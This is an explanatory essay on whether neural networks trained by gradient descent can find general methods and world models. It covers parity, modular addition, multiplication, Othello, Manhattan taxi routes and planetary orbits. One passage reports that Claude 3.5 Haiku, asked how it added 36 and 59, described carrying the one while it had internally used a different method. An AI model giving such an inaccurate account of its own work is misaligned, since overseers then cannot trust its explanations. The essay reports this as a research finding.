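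Landgrebe and Smith still hold this view. They keep the core argument in the second edition of their book (2025), and they defended the book in an interview shared on Stephan Kinsella's blog in *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their argument is much stronger against copying an individual mind into a computer, which they also reject. A faithful copy would have to track one particular complex system in detail, which general intelligence does not require.

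## Whether gradient descent can find the right network

Even if some network of practical size would be generally intelligent, gradient descent still has to find its weights. It can fail even when the task is simple, such as copying a number given as a string of bits. A network can do this with a weight of 1 between each input and the matching output, and 0 everywhere else. But *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an online post from the time of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, points out that a plain network trained only on odd numbers will not reliably copy even numbers.

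The output unit for the last bit shows why. Odd numbers always end in 1, so during training both the last input bit and the correct output are always 1. The other inputs end up with no influence, so the unit computes w × 1 + b, where w is the weight on the last bit and b is the bias. The slope of the loss is the same for w and b, so if both start at zero, they rise together and stop at 0.5 each, where the loss is zero. When given an even number, which ends in 0, the unit outputs 0.5. "Copy the last bit" and "always output 1" fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent ended up halfway between them.

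Training can fail by getting stuck at a high loss or by reaching a low loss with weights that compute the wrong function.

### Why large networks rarely get stuck

The older worry was that gradient descent would get stuck. It uses only the slope at the current weights, like a hiker walking downhill in thick fog who stops at the bottom of the first hollow, even if the valley floor is far below. Such a hollow is called a local minimum. The nonlinearities in a network can give its loss many local minima, and when the network has only a few weights, gradient descent can easily end in a bad one.

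Hollows are probably rarer among the flat spots of a loss surface with billions of weights, because the loss must not fall in any direction from the bottom of a hollow. Suppose each of 1,000 independent directions at a flat spot were as likely to curve down as up. The chance that all of them curved up would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so almost every flat spot would be a saddle point, from which the loss falls in at least one direction. Real loss surfaces aren't random like this, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

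Large networks also have many solutions. The equation 2w = 6 has one solution, but 2w₁ + 2w₂ = 6 has infinitely many, which form a line. A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in an enormous number of ways, and one of these is often close to where the search starts.

Theorists have proofs about training for very wide networks, where each weight has to move only slightly. Over such small moves, the output changes almost in proportion to the weights, so the squared error forms a single bowl with no separate hollows. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) cites several such proofs. It also cites tasks on which networks succeed only if their weights move far from their starting values and they develop new internal features. The bowl picture doesn't apply to those tasks, so theory explains only part of why training works as well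 as it does.

Some of the clearest failures also seem to have causes other than local minima. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes simple problems on which the usual methods fail or struggle, and traces the trouble to causes such as gradients that contain too little information.

### A network that memorized first and generalized later

The best-understood success is a network that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

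The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until after about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". Anyone who had stopped the experiment earlier would have concluded that the network had only memorized the training pairs.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds a and b:

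1. It turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, a becomes the angle A = 2πka/113 and b becomes B = 2πkb/113. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. It adds the angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. The attention and feed-forward parts carry out the multiplications.
3. For each possible answer c, it turns back by the angle for c and takes the cosine, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1 if c is right and is smaller otherwise.
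4. It adds up these scores for several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

With k = 1, the number 100 is 100/113 of a full turn and 50 is 50/113. Together they make one full turn and 37/113 of another. A full turn returns to the starting angle, so the sum has the same angle as 37. With only one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998, a very narrow margin. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

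To check this account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was noise.

They could also follow the change during training. The network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. The trigonometric mechanism formed over the next 8,000, although the loss on both training and test pairs hardly moved. The memorized answers then faded, and test performance jumped only then. The cause seems to be weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks every weight a little at each step. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than a memorized table, so weight decay favors it. The networks never generalized without weight decay or some similar pressure. The delay disappeared when they were trained on more data.

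This experiment refutes the claim that gradient descent can only store examples or pick up surface patterns. But the task is small, with fewer than 13,000 possible questions, and the test pairs came from the same range of numbers as the training pairs. The method a network learns also depends on the training settings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which other settings led to quite different mechanisms for the same sums.

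### Parity, where the slope carries almost no signal

Suppose a teacher secretly chooses some of the switches on a panel of 30. Each training example shows the positions of all 30 switches and whether the number of chosen switches that are on is odd or even. The learner has to predict odd or even for new positions. Such a rule is called a parity function, and a modest network can represent any of them.

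The problem is hard because finding only some of the secret switches does not make the learner's rule more accurate, so the learner gets no feedback that it is getting closer. Suppose the secret switches are 1, 2 and 3, and the current rule uses 1 and 2. The rule is right whenever switch 3 is off and wrong whenever it is on, so it is right half the time. A rule that used none of the secret switches would also be right half the time.

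Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a theorem. With d switches there are 2^d possible secret sets. For any fixed weights, the variance of the gradient (the list of slopes for all the weights) across these sets is at most G²/2^d, where G reflects how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For 30 switches, 2^d is about a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whichever set the teacher chose. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network won't help. In their experiment, the network had far more units than it needed, but at around 30 inputs it did no better than chance.

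The theorem does not quite prove that training must fail, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have to assume a tiny error in each gradient. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the secret set from exact gradients, and conjectures that gradient descent could learn parity if the starting weights were carefully chosen.

The size of the secret set also matters a great deal. Barak and colleagues studied sets of only two to four switches out of as many as 30, and many kinds of network learned them. The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of the number of switches, with a higher power for larger secret sets. This is close to the best possible for methods that learn only from noisy averages over the data. The error stayed near 50% for most of the training and then fell suddenly. As in the modular addition experiment, the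 networks were making progress while the error was flat, because the gradient contains a faint signal from the relevant switches at the start and training steadily amplifies it. If they had been searching at random, some would have succeeded early, but none did in a million runs.

Skeptics can still fairly object that gradient descent can be hopeless at finding large secret sets, a problem that another algorithm solves in an instant. Each example amounts to an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so a few dozen are usually enough to find the secret set by elimination, the method schools teach for simultaneous equations. But people can't spot 15 secret switches among 30 by looking at examples either. They can solve the problem if they know elimination, and so can a model that writes out the steps or runs a program. If even a small share of the labels are wrong, elimination fails, and theorists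 believe no method could then do fundamentally better than gradient descent does on small sets.

Rewarding partial progress also makes parity much easier to learn. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if the loss also scores intermediate parities and training supplies the correct earlier steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had earlier trained networks on images of sloping lines to say whether the number of lines with a certain slope was odd or even. Networks trained on each line's slope as well as the final answer learned much faster than networks trained only on the final answer, which made no progress on the larger versions of the task.

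### Four-digit multiplication

Long multiplication has the same kind of hidden intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, and the answer is 408. For two four-digit numbers, the units digit of the answer depends on one product of single digits, while the thousands digit depends on ten.

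Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 examples of four-digit multiplication that contained only the questions and answers. It got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the full answers. It learned the digits at both ends first and never learned the four in the middle. A model with 12 layers failed in the same way. The researchers describe the network as stuck in a local optimum, so the rule that large networks escape local optima has exceptions.

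They also trained a network of the same size that succeeded. Its first training examples spelled out the intermediate steps, and they removed a few more tokens of these steps in each pass through the data, until only the question and answer were left. This network got every test problem right without writing out any steps. Its first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collects the products that each digit of the answer needs. It represents digits with waves, much as the modular addition network represents numbers. The failed network had none of this structure.

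From this comparison, Bai and colleagues concluded that ordinary training had provided no signal that would lead the failed network to connect the middle digits of the answer with all the digits they depend on. They tested the idea by adding a term to the loss that trained the network to predict the running sum in each column (the 10 in the example above). With that one change, the original two-layer design reached 99%. So suitable weights existed for the failed network, but it needed a better training signal to reach them.

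Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes this diagnosis and blames the way people lay out the problem. On paper, every step of long multiplication involves only neighboring digits, but a transformer receives the numbers as one long string. Wei put the products of individual bits on a grid and trained a tiny network with 321 weights to update each cell from its immediate neighbors. After 15 seconds of training on numbers of up to 6 bits, the network multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without an error in the test. Transformers on the same grid learned each step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

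The two explanations overlap, because Wei's network trained on single steps of the correct procedure and so also received the intermediate results that ordinary training leaves out. Gradient descent set the weights in all of these experiments, including the successful ones. The failure is evidence that a larger network will not always work out the missing steps from final answers alone. It is much weaker evidence against gradient descent itself, because better training signals, designs and layouts all fixed the problem. Tools also help. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes non-transformer models that learned to multiply with a tool. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, they could handle numbers of 1,000 digits.

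Someone still had to know long multiplication to supply these aids, and nobody can write down the equivalent intermediate steps for good judgment or scientific insight. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because it needs no worked steps, but the model must first produce some successful attempts by chance.

### A proof that learning human behavior is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much broader claim. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so that a suitable program exists, and say they have proved that no one can find it by learning from data in a feasible amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with every advantage:

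1. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them, free of errors and bias.
2. She can use any learning method, present or future.
3. Her program has to fit within some fixed amount of memory, and she knows that a good enough program exists.
4. She doesn't need to match people closely. It is enough to have a reasonable chance of finding a program that picks human-like behavior slightly more often than random guessing would.

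The proof connects her task to an abstract puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a source of labeled examples and a promise that either some small, fast program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this puzzle is intractable.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, ran it on the puzzle's examples, and tested the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold. If repeated attempts all failed, the second almost certainly would. Her method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly, which is a contradiction. Her task is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as problems like finding 300 mutual friends on Facebook. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "at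 best decoys" of human minds.

The proof's weak point is the examples it uses. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, notes that the task begins with examples of human behavior, but the proof gives the learner examples from the puzzle, which can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. So the proof shows only that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists have known in some form for decades. Human behavior is far from arbitrary, since people's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess, and what they see has the regular structure of natural scenes.

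A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases people care about. Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to image recognition. The mathematics stays the same if "human behavior" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection for testing image recognition. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is impossible, but neural networks have done it since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

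A repaired proof would have to describe human behavior mathematically and show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to favor some patterns over others. Image networks, for example, do well partly because their design suits natural images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behavior unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

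Because the proof allows any method, it raises the question of whether it would also rule out human minds, which evolution produced without foresight. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that evolution solved a different problem, because it worked through survival and reproduction over billions of years and never had to match samples of human behavior. But that answer also exempts from the proof any engineer who doesn't rely on such samples alone, such as one who trains a model against a verifier.

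Children are harder to exempt from the proof. They learn language and customs largely from the behavior of the people around them, and from far fewer examples than a language model gets. Presumably they can do this because their brains start out with a structure that suits human life. If so, the right starting structure makes human behavior learnable, even for a learner that would fail on arbitrary patterns. This is Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias, and the proof does not show that only brains can have such a structure.

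Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem, but language models seem to meet it. Writing is human behavior, and a model that gives the next token of a text a probability of even 1%, out of a vocabulary of 250,000, does far better than chance. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so no single result can refute it, but it also gives no reason to expect failure at any particular level of complexity.

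### Piles of heuristics

A less formal objection is that a network could train successfully without becoming intelligent. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* compares such a network to a child who gets a decent mark in arithmetic without a general method, by memorizing special cases: anything times 0 is 0, anything times 1 is itself, and a single digit times 11 is that digit twice. The post suggests that language models could similarly produce convincing text by combining a massive collection of simple heuristics. It argues that intelligence needs something more like a program, with variables that can stand for anything and operations that work on whatever values they take. Its example is GPT-3, which could play decent chess but could not find its way through a small maze described in words.

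The post's author doesn't deny that a network could represent such a program, but doubts that gradient descent would find it. In the comments, the author compares language models to an enormous random forest, an older method that combines the votes of many decision trees. A random forest can also approximate any function, and it improves with more data, but few people expect one to become generally intelligent.

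The main critic in the comments replied that most of the post's arguments would also count against human intelligence. A human brain is also a finite network of cells, and its signals look no more like a program than matrix multiplications do. People navigate three dimensions easily and would struggle in ten, but this doesn't show that they have only memorized tricks for three. The critic also asked why a large enough collection of heuristics could not amount to intelligence, and noted that chain of thought lets a network run programs. Another commenter observed that digital computers build exact symbols out of continuous electrical currents, so smooth arithmetic does not prevent discrete reasoning.

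The author answered that brains don't start as blank slates and probably don't learn by gradient descent, so they might acquire structures that trained networks don't. This is a fair reply to the comparison with brains, but it leaves the claim about networks with little support. The critic thought the training data would push networks to learn such structures. A network can best predict the missing number in a text full of sums if it can actually add, and the same may hold for text full of reasoning.

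In the arithmetic experiments, weight decay moved the modular addition network from a memorized table to a general method, but the multiplication network learned only to get most of the digits right. Large language models seem to use both general methods and heuristics. Bai and colleagues cite one study in which such models add numbers with trigonometry, much like the modular addition network, and another in which they rely on a "bag of heuristics". Gradient descent can therefore find more than heuristics, but a correct answer on a familiar kind of problem doesn't show which kind of method the model used.

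## Whether a model that fits text statistics can also model the world

Researchers can examine the inside of a small network to find out whether it really adds. The question is much broader for a language model, because its training data is text on almost every subject. Many skeptics hold that such a model learns which words tend to follow which, but nothing about the things the words describe.

### The octopus, the parrot and the falling apple

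The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) give the most careful version of this view in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands connected by a telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

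The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with any object, so it repeats something B often said in similar conversations, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, but the octopus can't help.

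The argument behind the story has three steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which concerns something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives the expressions and nothing else.
3. Nobody can work out a relation from one side of it, so the model can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller make the same point about the programming language Java. Suppose someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does, and then asks it to run one. They think the request is absurd, because the code alone doesn't specify how to execute it. But they concede that real code collections include unit tests, which state the correct output for a given input, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests could conceivably learn what Java means. This is a large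 concession, because ordinary writing is also full of reports of what happened when somebody did something, from recipes to accident reports.

Searle stipulates that the answers from his Chinese room are perfect, but Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on text will eventually give answers that reveal its lack of understanding, so their argument can be tested. When they put the bear question to the 2019 model GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice, but this doesn't refute the argument, because many of them also train on images, and reinforcement learning lets them run programs and see the results. Bender and Koller say their conclusion doesn't cover systems trained on more than text, so their argument sets no limit on such systems.

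Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this view its slogan in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A stochastic parrot strings together pieces of language from its training data according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. People came to use the phrase to dismiss language models in general.

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argue in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* that machine learning describes and predicts but does not explain. Someone who lets go of an apple can describe what happens ("The apple falls") or predict it. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They say machine learning posits no causal mechanisms or physical laws, so it can't tell the possible from the impossible. In their view, such programs could learn that the earth is flat as readily as that it is round, and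 could learn languages that no human could.

Parts of the essay have not held up. Networks don't learn everything equally easily, as the parity experiments showed. The essay also suggests that a program may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate". It reports no test of this, and current models explain the sentence correctly. Aaronson noted with surprise in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that even many experts critical of language models refused to defend the essay. Still, the distinction between predicting and explaining doesn't depend on these examples.

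### Three meanings of "pattern-fitting"

Suppose someone drops a stone from 5, 20 and 45 meters and finds that it takes 1, 2 and 3 seconds to land. A learner could "fit the pattern" in these measurements in three ways. It could store the cases and look them up. It could blend the nearest cases, for example by averaging them. Or it could find the process that produced them, which here is t = √(2h/g), where h is height and g is the strength of gravity, about 10 on Earth and 1.6 on the Moon.

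| New question | Storing | Blending | Learning the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m on Earth | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| 12.5 m on Earth | no answer | 1.5 s | 1.6 s |
| 80 m on Earth | no answer | 3 s | 4 s |
| 20 m on the Moon | no answer | 2 s | 5 s |

The skeptical argument works only if language models just store or blend their training examples. If training can also lead a network to learn the process that produced the data, then "it only fits patterns" may be true but isn't an objection, since Newton fitted patterns too. Gradient descent can do this in at least one small case, since the network that learned addition modulo 113 first stored answers and later learned a general method.

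The table also shows why the dispute is hard to settle. At 12.5 meters, blending is nearly as good as the formula, so good performance on cases like those in the training data reveals little about which one a model is using. Researchers have to test the model on cases far from its training data, or look inside it, change what they find there and see whether the output changes to match.

Researchers look for what is usually called a world model, which *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes as a representation or mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure. This requires less than Bender and Koller do. If a network contained an accurate map of a city but nothing connected the map to real streets, Bender and Koller would deny that the network had learned what "street" means. But the map would still show that the network does more than store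 or blend its training data.

### Why good prediction might require a world model

The main reply to the skeptics is that a model can't predict text well without modeling what the text is about. For example, a story might read, "Marta put her keys in a blue tin and put the tin in the fridge. The next morning she found her keys in the..." If the next word is "fridge", a model that gave it a probability of 5% has a loss of 3.0 on that word, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.1. There are far too many such stories for a model to memorize, but keeping track of where things are works for all of them, so gradient descent tends to favor weights that do this.

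*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the more general claim that predicting the next token across sufficiently diverse data may teach a network many predictive models at once, including models of actions and their effects. *From Tokens to States* (2026) goes further and classifies language models as a special case of world models. It defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for how the state changes, and treats tokens as only the interface.

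Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proved an exact version of the reply for worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules, such as board games and street grids. If a model is always right about which tokens can come next, it has fully recovered the rules of that world, but a model can be right almost always without having recovered any of them.

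One example is a variant of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop disks until the board is full, and a move is legal whenever its column still has room. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. It is an excellent predictor by the usual measure, but it has no representation of the board.

The reply can also fail because two different models of the world may predict the training data equally well, and gradient descent may settle on the less useful one. Or training may never find a better model that exists, as happened with four-digit multiplication. So it takes experiments to find out whether prediction leads to a world model, and in which cases.

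### The board inside a network that saw only moves

The best-known positive result comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs flip to the other color. So whether a move is legal depends on the colors of discs all over the board, which keep changing.

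For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in transcripts of 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "E6". The data included no description of the board, of which squares are adjacent (such as E6 and E5), or of the discs' colors. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

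The researchers then checked whether the network had memorized its training games. Othello has four possible opening moves, so they trained another network on 20 million games that excluded one of those openings, and with it a quarter of all possible games. When tested on the full range of games, this network still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They trained probes to look for a board inside the network. A probe is a small separate classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. These probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was wrong about 26%, so the probe wasn't simply working out the board by itself.

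A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the team also edited the activations. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, such as black instead of white on E6, and then let the rest of the network run. The input was still the same list of moves, but the network's predictions changed to fit the edited board. This response would be unexpected from a network that had only stored or blended transcripts.

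At first, only nonlinear probes could read the board well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a linear probe is enough if it is trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, because the network represents the board that way.

The training data made a great difference, however. Li and colleagues trained a second network on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing, and it made illegal predictions 5% of the time. Vafa and colleagues later tested both networks by forcing unusual moves on them. The network trained on random games went on to play almost perfectly legal games, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players avoid most of the positions the rules allow, so their games contain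 much less information about the rules.

### Planning and arithmetic inside a language model

Othello is a toy world, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for similar structure in a full language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable stand-in for the network from components that each respond to a recognizable concept, then traced which components influenced a given answer.

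In one test, the model had to continue a rhyming poem whose first line ended with "grab it". Components for the word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those components, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". It had picked a rhyme in advance and wrote the line to end with it, although pretraining had scored its predictions only one token at a time.

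In another test, the model added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the rough size of the sum, another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation matched what people write about addition, but the model had actually used a different method that it developed in training. The example gives some support to both skeptics and their critics, because the model computed the sum but imitated text when explaining it.

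The tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even for those it explained only part of what happened inside the model. It shows that a language model does some planning and calculation internally, but not how much of the model's behavior works this way.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues ran the most influential test on the skeptical side. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and trained transformers on taxi rides, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One training set contained only shortest routes, a second had shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third had random walks through the city.

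The network trained on shortest routes did very well by ordinary standards. It found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, and nearly every turn it suggested was legal. These results could suggest that it had learned the map.

The researchers then compared pairs of rides that arrive at the same corner with the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both rides, but the networks often accepted a continuation after one and rejected it after the other. The networks also did badly with detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid rides from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%.

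Finally, the team drew the map implied by the rides of the random-walk network, which had done best. Some streets on the map ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct rides at the network's error rate, and the resulting map looked much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

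Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activations of the same networks and found that this conclusion was wrong about the random-walk network, whose activations contained an accurate map. The researchers could identify almost every intersection from those activations and usually predict where a given move would lead.

They also showed that the network used the map. In a "teleportation" test, they replaced the activation pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for an intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and patterns for random intersections worked only 8% of the time. A separate part of the activations served as a compass, and the researchers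 could steer the taxi in any direction they chose by changing it.

The network went wrong because it lost track of its position on the map, which also happens to people with good maps. It has to represent more than 4,500 intersections with vectors of 1,600 numbers, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. Its training rides began nine moves from the destination, but the test rides typically began 32 moves away. Late in a long ride, the signal for the current position could become so weak that the pattern for another intersection overrode it, and the network suggested a turn that would have been legal at that one. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

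The networks trained on shortest routes had a sense of direction but hardly any map.

| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Valid rides with 10% random detours | 8% | 100% |
| Valid rides with 75% random detours | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections that a probe identifies reliably | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Streets that a probe recovers | 23.5% | 89.2% |

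The first three rows come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues. The shortest-route network's smaller size and training set probably aren't the main reason for the difference. The network trained on varied shortest routes was as large as the random-walk network and had 31 million rides to learn from, yet it reliably represented only 17% of the intersections. Shortest routes rarely include wrong turns, so a network can predict them well without learning where the other streets lead. Random walks go everywhere, so a network trained on them by the same procedure learns a map.

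### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

The question Chomsky and colleagues raised about the apple has a close counterpart in astronomy. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The law also applies to tides, comets and falling apples.

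In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would learn the law of gravity by learning to predict orbits. They trained one with 109 million weights on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further on examples of the force acting on a planet. A network that had already learned the law should need very few examples to predict this force.

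The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to find the formula that best fit its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different laws, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. They concluded that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

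They also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which must have read about Newton's law many times. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, but the prompt didn't say that these values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now several generations old.

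Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the setup. The 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and each token started as a random vector, so the network began with no information about which points in space were close together. After 20 billion tokens of training, it had still learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly discover a law that depends on them.

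Liu and colleagues instead gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small errors to the positions during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes. Given 100 earlier positions, it still didn't learn Newton's law. Like Kepler, it fitted an ellipse to the positions and continued along it, and its activations encoded the ellipse's dimensions almost perfectly.

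Then they limited the network to the last two positions. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, but enough to calculate the planet's next position if one can work out the force. This network's activations encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. It had learned something like Newton's approach without being given a formula for gravity.

The ellipse network made better long-range predictions because fitting a curve to many points evens out small errors. Training for accuracy alone therefore favored Kepler's approach over Newton's. Chomsky and colleagues are right that a model can predict well without learning the underlying law, but the two-position network is a counterexample to their claim that machine learning can't find such a law. However, the researchers knew which law they were looking for and chose the restriction that led to it. Their probes also show only that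 the activations encode the force, and the network couldn't have written the law down.

The ellipse also complicates the distinction between blending and learning the process, because a model can capture some of a world's structure and miss the part that a new problem requires. A network that finds the ellipse has found a real and exact regularity and isn't averaging remembered orbits. But the ellipse would help little if a second star passed through the system, whereas Newton's law would still apply.

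### Large models in invented worlds

Nobody can yet analyze the largest language models as completely as the taxi network, so researchers mostly have to judge them by their answers. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it often judged a further statement possible after one set and impossible after the other.

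Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested the newer models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their training data includes many physics textbooks, so they could answer questions about real physics correctly from memory. Zhang therefore invented worlds with different laws. In one, force equals mass times velocity, so pushing a cart twice as hard makes it go twice as fast, and the cart stops as soon as the pushing stops. The models received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to work out the rules, state them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations and review their own work.

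A run passed only if the model got through every scored stage. In the world just described, 6 of 15 runs passed, the same as in a world that followed Aristotle's physics. None of the 15 runs passed in the hardest world, Decay World, which had unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. There the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got the amount wrong by reverting to the formulas of real physics. When a run contained an error, the model's own review missed it at least two thirds of the time.

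A learner that blends the new world with the familiar one would be expected to make these errors. Blending makes it harder to explain the correct directions and the dozen complete passes in the two easier worlds, because those required the models to use the observations instead of the physics most common in their training text. The test is small, and it can't distinguish a failed run that lacked the right rules from one that had them but applied the wrong ones. The taxi network shows how different those two failures can be.

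### What remains of the argument

A model can fit the statistics of a sequence and also model the world behind it, so the skeptics' key premise that the two exclude each other is false as a general claim. The Othello network and the random-walk taxi network were trained only on sequences of tokens, and both developed an internal model that researchers could read, edit and watch in use. Training only on next-token prediction is therefore not a reason to conclude that a system has no world model.

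The weaker premise, that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a world model, has held up well. The shortest-route networks and the network trained on Othello championships are clear examples, and the orbit studies show that even a network that finds real structure may find less than its users hoped. A skeptic can reasonably ask for evidence about each domain, beyond a high score on familiar cases, before granting that a model understands it.

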